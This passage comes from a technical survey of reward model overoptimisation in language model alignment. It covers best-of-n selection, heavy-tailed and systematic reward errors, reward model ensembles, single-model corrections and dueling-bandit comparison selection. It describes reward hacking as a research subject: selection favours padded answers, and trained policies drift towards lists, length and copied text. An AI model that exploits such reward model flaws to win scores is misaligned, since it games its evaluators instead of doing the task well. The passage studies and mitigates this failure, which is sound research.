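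In this Gaussian case, more candidates always help, even if the reward model is imperfect. A reward model with 75% accuracy needs about 100 candidates to do as well as a perfect one does with 16.

### How selection finds a systematic error

Suppose the reward model gives a bonus for length. Of the language model's answers, 30% are good, and their true reward and score are both 1. Another 68% are poor, and their true reward and score are both 0. The remaining 2% are equally poor but heavily padded, and the bonus raises their score to 1.3. Best-of-n returns a padded answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

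| n | Good answer returned (%) | Padded answer returned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 71 | 8 |
| 8 | 81 | 15 |
| 16 | 72 | 28 |
| 64 | 27 | 73 |
| 256 | 1 | 99 |

This reward model scores a good answer above a bad one 97% of the time. Increasing the number of candidates to about eight mostly replaces poor picks with good ones, but adding more mostly replaces good picks with padded ones.

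For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that choosing between two candidates beats taking one exactly when the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one more than half the time. This pairwise accuracy does not guarantee that adding more candidates will help. When the number of candidates, n, is large, the outcome depends on the highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at n = 64 about half the picks come from the top 1% of the score distribution. An error confined to that 1% would barely affect pairwise accuracy, which averages over all pairs.

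### Heavy-tailed and uneven errors

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a response scores 10, which is the sum of its true reward and an error, and true rewards are standard normal. If errors are also standard normal, a true reward of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true reward of 0 with an error of 10, because two large deviations are far more probable than one enormous one. If errors instead follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first, so an extremely high score is evidence of an extreme error.

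As another example, suppose 30% of answers are right. Right answers score 1 plus an error, and wrong answers score 0 plus an error. The odds that an answer with score S is right are 0.3/0.7 times the ratio of the error density at S − 1 to the error density at S.

- With standard normal errors, the ratio of densities is e^(S − 1/2). It grows without limit, so the share of right answers among the picks approaches 100%.
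- With Laplace errors of scale 1, whose density falls by the same factor for each unit of distance, the ratio is always e for scores above 1. The share of right answers levels off at 54%.
- With Student's t errors, the ratio approaches 1. The share of right answers returns to 30%, and selection has gained nothing.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for independent errors and rewards within a fixed range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for responses that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of those responses returns to what it would be without selection if the errors have much heavier tails than the true rewards. The average grows without limit if the errors have light enough tails and true reward has no upper limit.

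True reward may not start to fall until n is too large to matter in practice. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, it began to fall before n = 512 for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but was still rising at that point with 30 degrees, although in theory it must eventually fall. Best-of-n also limits the effect of extreme scores, since it can make no response more than n times as likely as it was before selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for one class of heavy-tailed rewards, the selected response's score grows no faster than a power of log n, though this doesn't mean that quality improves.

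Gaussian errors can cause the same failure if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Yano and colleagues analyse right answers whose scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with a lower mean μ_w and a larger standard deviation σ_w. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

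If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, n\* is about 23. If the second standard deviation is 1.2, n\* is about 270,000. A small mistake in estimating a standard deviation can therefore make the formula useless for choosing n. Gui and colleagues show that, if the reward model's errors are largest for the worst responses, selection can eventually do worse than picking a candidate at random.

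### Distance from the base model

Researchers often compare selection rules by how far they move from the language model's ordinary behaviour, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that best-of-n returns, one takes the logarithm of how many times as likely best-of-n is to return it as the base model is to write it. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. If a share u of the base model's responses score lower than a given response, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average comes to

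log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16, 5.2 at n = 500 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the sample is unlikely to contain duplicates. This is a reasonable assumption for longer responses, such as condolence letters, but not for one-line factual answers, such as the name of South Africa's president.

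In the Gaussian case, the gain in true reward is proportional to mₙ and so grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues used this square root, d, as their measure of distance, because the KL divergence itself behaves like a squared distance. They found that the gold score after best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at d = 2 (about 150 candidates) and return to zero at d = 4 (about 24 million candidates).

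Gao and colleagues' gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 90,000 training comparisons. The reward models trained on these labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and all of them selected from responses by a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β, which means a milder decline. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

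Independent Gaussian errors can't produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues mainly blame systematic errors on unusual responses. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold model shared their architecture, so the curves are better evidence for the general pattern than for the value of n at which a current reward model starts to fail.

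### How often best-of-n fails

Current evidence suggests that most failures come from uneven or systematic errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model gave to 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found only sequences that had modest scores and that the Llama model would almost never write.

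A Starling reward model of the same size nevertheless did worse than random selection on code. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on PPE's five sets of automatically checked tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on the same set of programming problems. Starling's top-scoring program out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. The loss was 17.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model and 7.6 points for Nemotron-340B. Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate with two candidates and lost 5.9 points by 32.

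Most of the combinations that failed at the top of the score range also had low accuracy overall. Accuracy at the top predicted almost perfectly where limiting n would help, but ordinary pairwise accuracy on the same task did nearly as well. Reward models with high accuracy but a serious flaw at the top, like the one in the padding example, seem to be rare in these tests. The spread of the highest scores can be measured without knowing the right answers, but it predicted worse than guessing.

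Failures may become more common as the number of candidates grows. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Under their Gaussian model, this greater variance means that accuracy eventually falls as candidates are added.

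The input format can also make a reward model fail. In Gui and colleagues' tests on mathematics, a Tulu reward model that saw both question and answer was most accurate at n = 64. When it saw only the answer, its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat format, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing question.

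### Changing the selection rule

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half the prompts to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, then tested those limits on the other half. Compared with best-of-32, this improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six problem combinations. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was only 0.85 points. The method needs a set of responses already marked right or wrong.

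Yano and colleagues' rule needs no such marks. As responses arrive, it fits two normal distributions to their scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers, and stops once the number of candidates exceeds n\*, but never before 32. On problems where best-of-n got worse with more candidates, the rule was more accurate and used fewer candidates. However, the main results are for the reward model RAMO, chosen because such problems were especially common with it. The rule is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated spread, because n\* is.

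Other rules keep all the candidates but don't always return the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(score/t), where a larger t makes the choice more random. It also studies Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a rank-based version of soft best-of-n gained almost as much as limiting n, an average of 9.2 points on the problem combinations and 0.68 overall.

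Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse what the best possible rule could achieve. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's responses, and let C measure how far the base model is from a good policy, with larger values when it rarely writes the responses that policy favors. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is large enough compared with C, then best-of-n's loss compared with the good policy is at most a constant times

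R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

As n grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates. Even with the best n, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas under the best possible rule it shrinks in proportion to ε. Reducing ε to an eighth would therefore reduce the worst-case loss to a quarter under best-of-n and to an eighth under the best rule. These bounds can overstate the loss for a particular reward model, because ε² includes errors common to all candidates.

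Huang and colleagues' own rule, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the better rate. It sets a threshold λ so that the candidates' scores exceed λ by an average of β, counting candidates below λ as zero. It then returns a candidate with probability proportional to its excess over λ. For the four answers about the president, which scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a β of 0.1 gives λ = 0.4. Given enough draws, the rule would return A 75% of the time and C 25%. A larger β spreads the choice over more candidates.

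In the padding example, the pessimistic rule with a β of 0.2 would return a good answer 91% of the time with any large number of candidates. Best-of-n peaks at 81% and then falls towards zero as n grows, and soft best-of-n with many candidates reaches at most about 79%. The pessimistic rule does better because the bonus makes a padded answer only about 1.5 times as likely to win as a good one, whereas under best-of-n the padded answer always wins.

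Actual gains have been less consistent. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from picking among up to 8,192 candidates, compared with a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
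| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The pessimistic rule clearly prevented harm with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept n fixed for best-of-n. A well-chosen n might have closed much of the gap. Huang and colleagues note that their theory predicts near-optimal results for a well-tuned best-of-n when answers are simply right or wrong, and they expect the pessimistic rule to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality.

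### Model size, labels and noise

In the textbook account, a more flexible model has less bias and more variance, and more labels reduce the variance. If a share q of labels is flipped at random, a close comparison carries only about (1 − 2q)² as much information, so compensating takes about four times as many labels when q is a quarter and nine times as many when it is a third. If the judges make consistent mistakes, however, the reward model learns them as bias.

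Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the number of labels affects selection. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. Each trained model then picked from n responses per prompt, with n as high as 8,192. With m comparisons, the highest gold score over all values of n closely followed a + b√(log m), so each further improvement takes many times more labels. The fit was slightly looser when randomness in the gold model's labelling reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest model, log m fitted about as well as √(log m).

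The theory also implies that the useful distance from the base model grows with log m, so a developer with more comparisons can use a larger n. In the experiment, however, each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger training sets also covered more prompts. The smallest set covered only two. The results therefore don't show the effect of collecting more comparisons for the same prompts.

Contrary to the textbook account, adding parameters to a large network often doesn't increase its total error. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the largest reward models were best even though all sizes learned from the same 90,000 comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, which wasn't noticeably lower for larger models, the larger models generally improved faster, probably because a larger pretrained model starts with better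 features and needs to change less to fit the comparisons. The gold scores don't show whether bias or variance fell. The experiments also didn't test the condition under which flexible models should perform worst, because the labels contained no random noise.

Reward models with far more parameters than labels don't necessarily memorise those labels. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, found that a trained reward model contradicted about 25% of the labels it had learned from. They removed those pairs and trained a small extra network to correct the model's scores. On RMB's best-of-n tests, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.4% for harmlessness but only from 33.1% to 33.4% for helpfulness. The filter also removes correct labels where the reward model was wrong, so it can reinforce the model's existing biases.

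Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, blame overoptimisation on both noisy labels and shortcuts such as length and style. Their reward model scores each response with a small number of non-negative features, which restricts its flexibility and is meant to exclude the shortcuts. Using a smaller network may instead increase reliance on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, among policies trained without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. But large models can also be unreliable at the top of the score range, as Nemotron-340B's losses on code show.

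## Averaging several reward models

Best-of-n favors responses that the reward model overrates. An ensemble weakens this effect by scoring every response with several separately trained reward models and combining the scores. A response that one model overrates by chance is less likely to be selected if the other models rate it correctly.

### How much error averaging removes

Suppose each member's scores have an error variance of 1, of which 0.25 comes from errors that all members make and 0.75 from errors that are independent between members. The mean of k members' scores then has an error variance of

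0.25 + 0.75/k

The table shows what this means for best-of-16 under the Gaussian selection formula from the previous section.

| Members | Error variance | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 80 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 82 | 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 85 | 1.58 |

Averaging five reward models achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. If 0.75 of the variance were shared instead of 0.25, five models would reach 1.32 and an unlimited number only 1.33.

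*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same distinction applies to policy training. As the number of ensemble members grows, training on the ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but a gap remains if they share errors.

The error that the reward models share includes all of the bias and can include much of the variance. Models trained on the same comparisons share the errors caused by the peculiarities of that sample, so averaging over random seeds removes only the variance that the seeds cause. For linear heads with a ridge penalty, that variance is zero, so averaging over seeds changes nothing.

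Training each reward model in an ensemble on different comparisons makes their errors more independent, but each model is less accurate because it learns from less data. If five models each learn from a fifth of the data, each has roughly five times the sampling variance of one model trained on all of it. Averaging the five only brings the variance back down to about that of the single model, so an ensemble can't replace collecting more labels.

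### Four designs

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three designs in the table. In its notation, M is the number of parameters in the backbone, L is the number in a linear head, and A is the number in a low-rank adapter.

| Design | Parameters for k members | Backbone runs per response |
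|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | k |
| Shared backbone, separate adapters | M + kL + kA | k |
| Shared backbone, separate linear heads | M + kL | 1 |
| Averaged weights | M + L | 1 |

Three separate reward models with 7-billion-parameter backbones have 21 billion parameters in total. Three linear heads on one shared backbone add only about 12,000 parameters, and three typical adapters add perhaps 13 million. Although adapters save memory, they don't reduce computation. Each one changes the activations inside the backbone, so the system has to process every response once per adapter.

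Linear heads on a shared backbone are the cheapest design that still allows members to disagree, but the mean of their scores is just another linear score:

(1/k) Σ wᵢ · e(x, y) = w̄ · e(x, y)

where w̄ is the average of the members' weights. Once training is over, a single head could replace the whole ensemble without changing any mean score. Any benefit from averaging must come from the averaged weights being better than those of a typical single head. The heads are likely to differ most in directions that the comparisons don't cover, where each one stays close to its random starting values. Their disagreement can therefore help flag unfamiliar responses, though only under a rule that uses more than the mean.

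Averaging the members' weights extends this idea to the whole network. Zhang and colleagues cite *WARM*, a 2024 paper by Ramé and colleagues, as an example. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member, but it doesn't measure how much the members disagree. The members must also start from the same pretrained backbone, because weights in the same position of two separately pretrained networks usually have different functions.

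How independent the reward models are depends heavily on whether they were pretrained separately. For *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version into five reward models. At the largest size, two reward models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they came from the same pretrained version and in 40% if they did not. Two random picks would match in 6% of cases.

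The same experiment measured how much a reward model overrates its own picks. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. So an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed would detect slightly less than half of the overrating that separately pretrained models detect. This comparison can't detect errors that all 25 models share.

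### Ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compares three rules for combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The minimum avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member does not overrate it. The variance penalty lowers the score of responses on which the members disagree. In the following invented example, with λ = 0.5, each rule picks a different candidate.

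| Candidate | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 3.0, 0.5 | **2.50** | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| B | 2.8, 2.0, 1.2 | 2.00 | 1.2 | **1.79** |
| C | 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 | 1.60 | **1.5** | 1.60 |

If all the scores are equally reliable, the mean is the natural choice because it uses every member's score and removes the most independent error. The other rules make sense if errors tend to be larger when the members disagree. The third member's low score for A could mean that the other two overrated A, or that the third underrated it.

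Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined in each reward model's scores for a prompt. This constant doesn't affect a single model's ranking, but it can change which response the cautious rules pick. If the third member added 3 to all its scores for this prompt, its own ranking and the ranking by the mean would stay the same, but the minimum and the variance penalty would both now pick A. *Helping or Herding?* avoids this problem by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(preferred) + r(rejected))², which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.

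The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in the table doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the penalised rule then picks C rather than B. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this, because the standard deviation doubles along with the mean.

### Experiments with best-of-n

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five small reward models on the same labels. These models differed only in the starting weights of their heads and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels. They then used 44-million-parameter reward models to select from up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

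With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single models. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale, so they are better evidence that ensembles help than of how much they help. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation with either kind of label, while using the mean score did with noisy labels. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

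Later experiments gave less reason to prefer the cautious rules. The table shows win rates from *Helping or Herding?* for ensembles of five reward models whose scores were averaged. A win means that a larger T5 reward model rated the response the ensemble chose above an ordinary response.

| Task | Member size | Single model (%) | Different fine-tuning seeds (%) | Different pretraining seeds (%) |
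|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Here the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. A penalty based on the standard deviation did better in some of the tests on summaries with the two smaller sizes, but by at most one percentage point. These results may differ from Coste and colleagues' because of the number of candidates. A set of 12,500 responses is much more likely to include one that a single member overrates enormously, and the mean gives little protection against that.

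The table also shows that averaging five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters did about as well on summaries as one model of 3 billion, and slightly better on dialogue, with a similar total number of parameters. But five models of 220 million did worse than one of 770 million on both tasks. Few developers would pretrain five backbones for such a gain, and when the averaged models started from the same backbone, the gain over one model was only 1.4 to 2.6 points.

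The judge in this table was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons, also judged the largest models' picks. By its judgments, single models again did significantly worse on both tasks, but the advantage of different pretraining seeds over different fine-tuning seeds was significant only for summaries.

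Zhang and colleagues compared the designs that need less computation, using ensembles of three reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 candidates, separate models and adapters had the highest win rates, and both beat a single reward model. With PPO, adapters did best. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, policies trained with adapters scored 4.35 and those trained with linear heads scored 4.20, each with a margin of error of about 0.1. Using the mean reward worked about as well as applying a penalty based on the standard deviation.

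The adapters' advantage may come partly from how they were trained, not only from their greater independence. Adapters alone worked poorly, so Zhang and colleagues first retrained the whole backbone with three linear heads on one dataset, then trained the adapters and heads on a second dataset of human preferences. The linear-head ensemble also learned from both datasets, but without this final stage on human preferences.

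Linear heads may be enough for some uses. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies with PPO using three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone. This reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model, and Zhang and colleagues describe the results as similar to those of a full ensemble.

Ensembles built on frozen embeddings take so little compute to train that they can be tested in many conditions. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues trained 12,000 small models, which formed 1,200 ensembles of ten, in less than a day on one CPU server. Averaging clearly improved the results, but the gain shrank as the labels became cleaner and was smallest when only about 5% were wrong. We would expect this if noisy labels mainly add variance.

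It is less clear why boosted trees gained more than MLPs. Under LightGBM's default settings, the random seed has no effect, so ten tree models trained on the same comparisons would be identical. Their gain presumably depended on training the members on different samples, so that averaging would reduce the trees' sensitivity to particular comparisons. Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of ensembles to conservative modelling, but they used the mean, which isn't a conservative rule, and lower variance is a simpler explanation.

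### Faults that all members share

The main objection to ensembles is that members trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with padded answers, if every member gives padding the same bonus, the ensemble's mean, minimum and penalised scores all include that bonus in full. Measuring disagreement between members doesn't reveal the error, because they all make it equally.

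*Helping or Herding?* documents several such faults in policies trained with PPO, even when the ensemble members were pretrained differently. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training on the ensemble's mean score, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summary less useful.

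The paper suggests that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Best-of-n stays closer to the language model's ordinary behaviour than heavily trained policies do, so it should select responses far from the training data less often, but a large n makes them more likely.

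This also helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance, together with a small KL penalty, stopped overoptimisation under PPO. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance. Their gold model supplied all the training labels, and any errors in them were random reversals. Human labels can also contain consistent preferences for length or format, which every model in the ensemble learns.

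### Correcting a single reward model

Two recent methods try to make one reward model more reliable without training several. In the energy-based method of Lochab and Zhang, the small correcting network takes an embedding e and a possible score r, and outputs a number f(e, r) that is larger when the two fit together. This defines a distribution over scores:

p(r | e) ∝ exp(f(e, r))

During training, the network learns to distinguish the original model's score, with a little noise added, from 768 decoy scores drawn at random around it. To correct a new response's score, the system takes up to 50 small steps to search for the score r with the highest f(e, r). The search starts from the original score if it lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random value in that range.

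The training targets are the original model's own scores, so the network can mainly correct scores that are inconsistent with those of similar responses. Removing pairs on which that model contradicted the human labels adds some outside information. The table compares the method with three-model ensembles, using 44-million-parameter reward models trained the same way as Coste and colleagues'.

| Method | RMB average (%) | RewardBench (%) | Parameters (millions) | Scoring time (seconds) |
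|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 42.7 | 55.1 | 44 | 22 |
| Ensemble, mean | 41.9 | 55.1 | 132 | 65 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 41.1 | 55.0 | 132 | 65 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 41.6 | 55.2 | 132 | 65 |
| Energy-based correction | 46.0 | 56.2 | 45 | 43 |

The ensembles scored lower than the single model on RMB and about the same on RewardBench, although similar ensembles had improved selection in Coste and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used the same kind of prompts and responses for training and selection, while these benchmarks contain material unlike the training data. The single model was right on only about half of RMB's pairs, so averaging had little useful signal to recover.

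The Bayesian model of Duan and colleagues changes the reward model itself. Its score is

r(x, y) = Σ θⱼ(x, y) Φⱼ

where θⱼ measures how strongly feature j is present in the response and Φⱼ is that feature's weight, which is the same for all responses. There are 1,024 features, and neither factor can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each factor instead of a fixed value. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a prior that favors small values, so that most features contribute little to any one score.

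With 40,000 comparisons and a Gemma-2B backbone, the Bayesian model scored 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 65.2% for an ensemble and 64.5% for a single Bradley-Terry model. With 400,000 comparisons, the Bayesian model scored 73.2%, and the ensemble did worse than the single model (67.0% against 68.2%). When a quarter of the 40,000 labels were wrong, the Bayesian model scored 67.6% and the single model 61.1%.

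The Bayesian model also seems to reduce an error that ensembles tend to share. On a set of pairs in which the worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.12 for the Bayesian model. The prior's contribution is less clear. Reducing the weight of the penalty to a tenth left RewardBench accuracy at 72.7%, so the additional non-negative layer may account for much of the gain.

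Both methods need much less computation than an ensemble. The Bayesian layer added 7.7% to training time for the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the gains were much smaller for stronger reward models. On RewardBench, the energy-based correction raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 93.1% to 93.4%, and the Bayesian version raised it to 93.6% after further training.

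## Choosing which responses to compare

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses drawn at random from a language model. Many of these comparisons help little because the reward model already predicts the result or because the result would not change which response it picks. A system that chooses its own comparisons can look for the ones that would reduce its errors most.

### Comparisons as a bandit problem

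In each round of a contextual dueling bandit, the agent chooses two responses to a prompt and learns only which one the judge prefers. The agent here is a reward model with a rule for choosing the pair.

Regret measures how much reward the agent gave up by its choice. If r\* is the true reward and y\* is the best available response, the average regret of a round is

r\*(x, y\*) − (r\*(x, y₁) + r\*(x, y₂))/2

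Weak regret counts only the better of the two responses. Suppose the scores of answers A to D about South Africa's president (0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2) were their true rewards. Showing A and C would give an average regret of 0.1 and a weak regret of zero. Showing B and D would give an average regret of 0.45 and a weak regret of 0.4.

A good agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If it grows as √T, for example, the average regret per round falls by 90% when T grows a hundredfold.

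How much regret matters depends on who gives the feedback. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish two situations. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and a poor response then serves the user badly. When a company pays annotators instead, bad responses don't hurt users, and the company cares only about how good the final model is and how many labels it had to buy. Bandit theorists call the first problem "explore and exploit" and the second "best arm identification", and a rule that works well for one may work badly for the other.

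### Confidence sets and informative pairs

With a linear head on fixed embeddings, an agent can calculate its uncertainty about the head's weights. The comparisons so far give an estimate of the weights and a Fisher information matrix I. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, called a confidence set. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons cover and wide in the others.

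An optimistic agent gives each response the highest score it could get under any plausible weights, known as the confidence set, then picks the response with the highest score. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains why this works for bandits that choose one response at a time. If the true weights are in the confidence set, the chosen response's optimistic score is at least as high as the best response's true reward. The regret therefore can't exceed the width of the chosen response's confidence interval. Either the chosen response is nearly the best, or its interval is wide and trying the response will narrow the interval.

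To choose a pair to compare, the algorithm in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) first discards every response that some other response beats under all plausible weights. It then compares the two remaining responses whose score gap is most uncertain. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that a similar rule never discards the best response while the confidence set contains the true weights, and that each round's regret is at most the width of the confidence interval for the chosen pair's score gap.

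In the earlier two-component example, the weights were (0.8, −0.5), and 100 comparisons had covered only the direction in which A and B differ. With a ridge penalty of 1 and a margin of two standard deviations, A leads B by between 0.25 and 1.05, so the rule discards B. C's lead over A is between −1.26 and 1.56, so the rule compares A and C.

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, picks the comparisons that would shrink the confidence set most, without considering regret. The confidence set is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to 1/√det(I), so these are the comparisons that raise the determinant most. The table shows the effect of one more comparison, with the ridge penalty included in I.

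| Pair | Difference between embeddings | First response's chance of winning (%) | Increase in the determinant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.5, −0.5) | 65.7 | 0.9 |
| C and A | (0.5, 0.5) | 53.7 | 12.4 |
| C and B | (1.0, 0.0) | 69.0 | 11.6 |

Another comparison of A and B adds very little, because the first 100 already cover that direction. Comparing C with A adds about 13 times as much. D-optimal design rates comparing C with B almost as highly, although B is very probably worse than A. Including B would make no difference to a paid annotator, but a user would needlessly see a poor response.

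Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal designs, and the related G-optimal designs that minimise the variance of predictions, mainly offer worst-case guarantees and don't adapt to the difficulty of the problem. Both can use labels on directions that don't affect the order of any responses. Zhao and Jun's own method has a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the problem is.

### What regret bounds assume

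The usual proof for the linear case adds up the interval widths over all T rounds. With k embedding components, the confidence set's radius grows roughly as √k and the sum of the uncertainties roughly as √(kT), so total regret is at most about k√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 2,048 components and 40,000 comparisons, k√T is about 410,000, ten times the number of rounds, so unless the constants are small, the bound doesn't rule out any possible amount of regret.

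No algorithm can keep regret from growing with the embedding dimension k on every problem. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) constructs problems in which an agent has to learn the sign of each weight separately. Even when the embeddings have bounded length, weak regret over T rounds then grows at least in proportion to √(kT). The number of rounds needed to reach a given regret per round is therefore proportional to k in the worst case.

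These bounds also assume that the true reward is linear in the embedding, that judges' choices follow a known formula such as Bradley-Terry, and that rewards stay within a fixed range. The range matters because the bounds usually contain a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible score gaps. This factor is about 10 if the largest gap is 2, and about 150 if it is 5.

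Regret also compares the agent's response only with the best one it could have chosen. If all the candidates for a prompt are poor, an agent can have zero regret and still return a poor answer.

### D-optimal design with a neural head

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to an MLP with three hidden layers by treating everything below its last layer as fixed. To compute the Fisher information, they use the output of the last hidden layer in place of the embedding, and the current model's predicted probability that one response in each pair beats the other.

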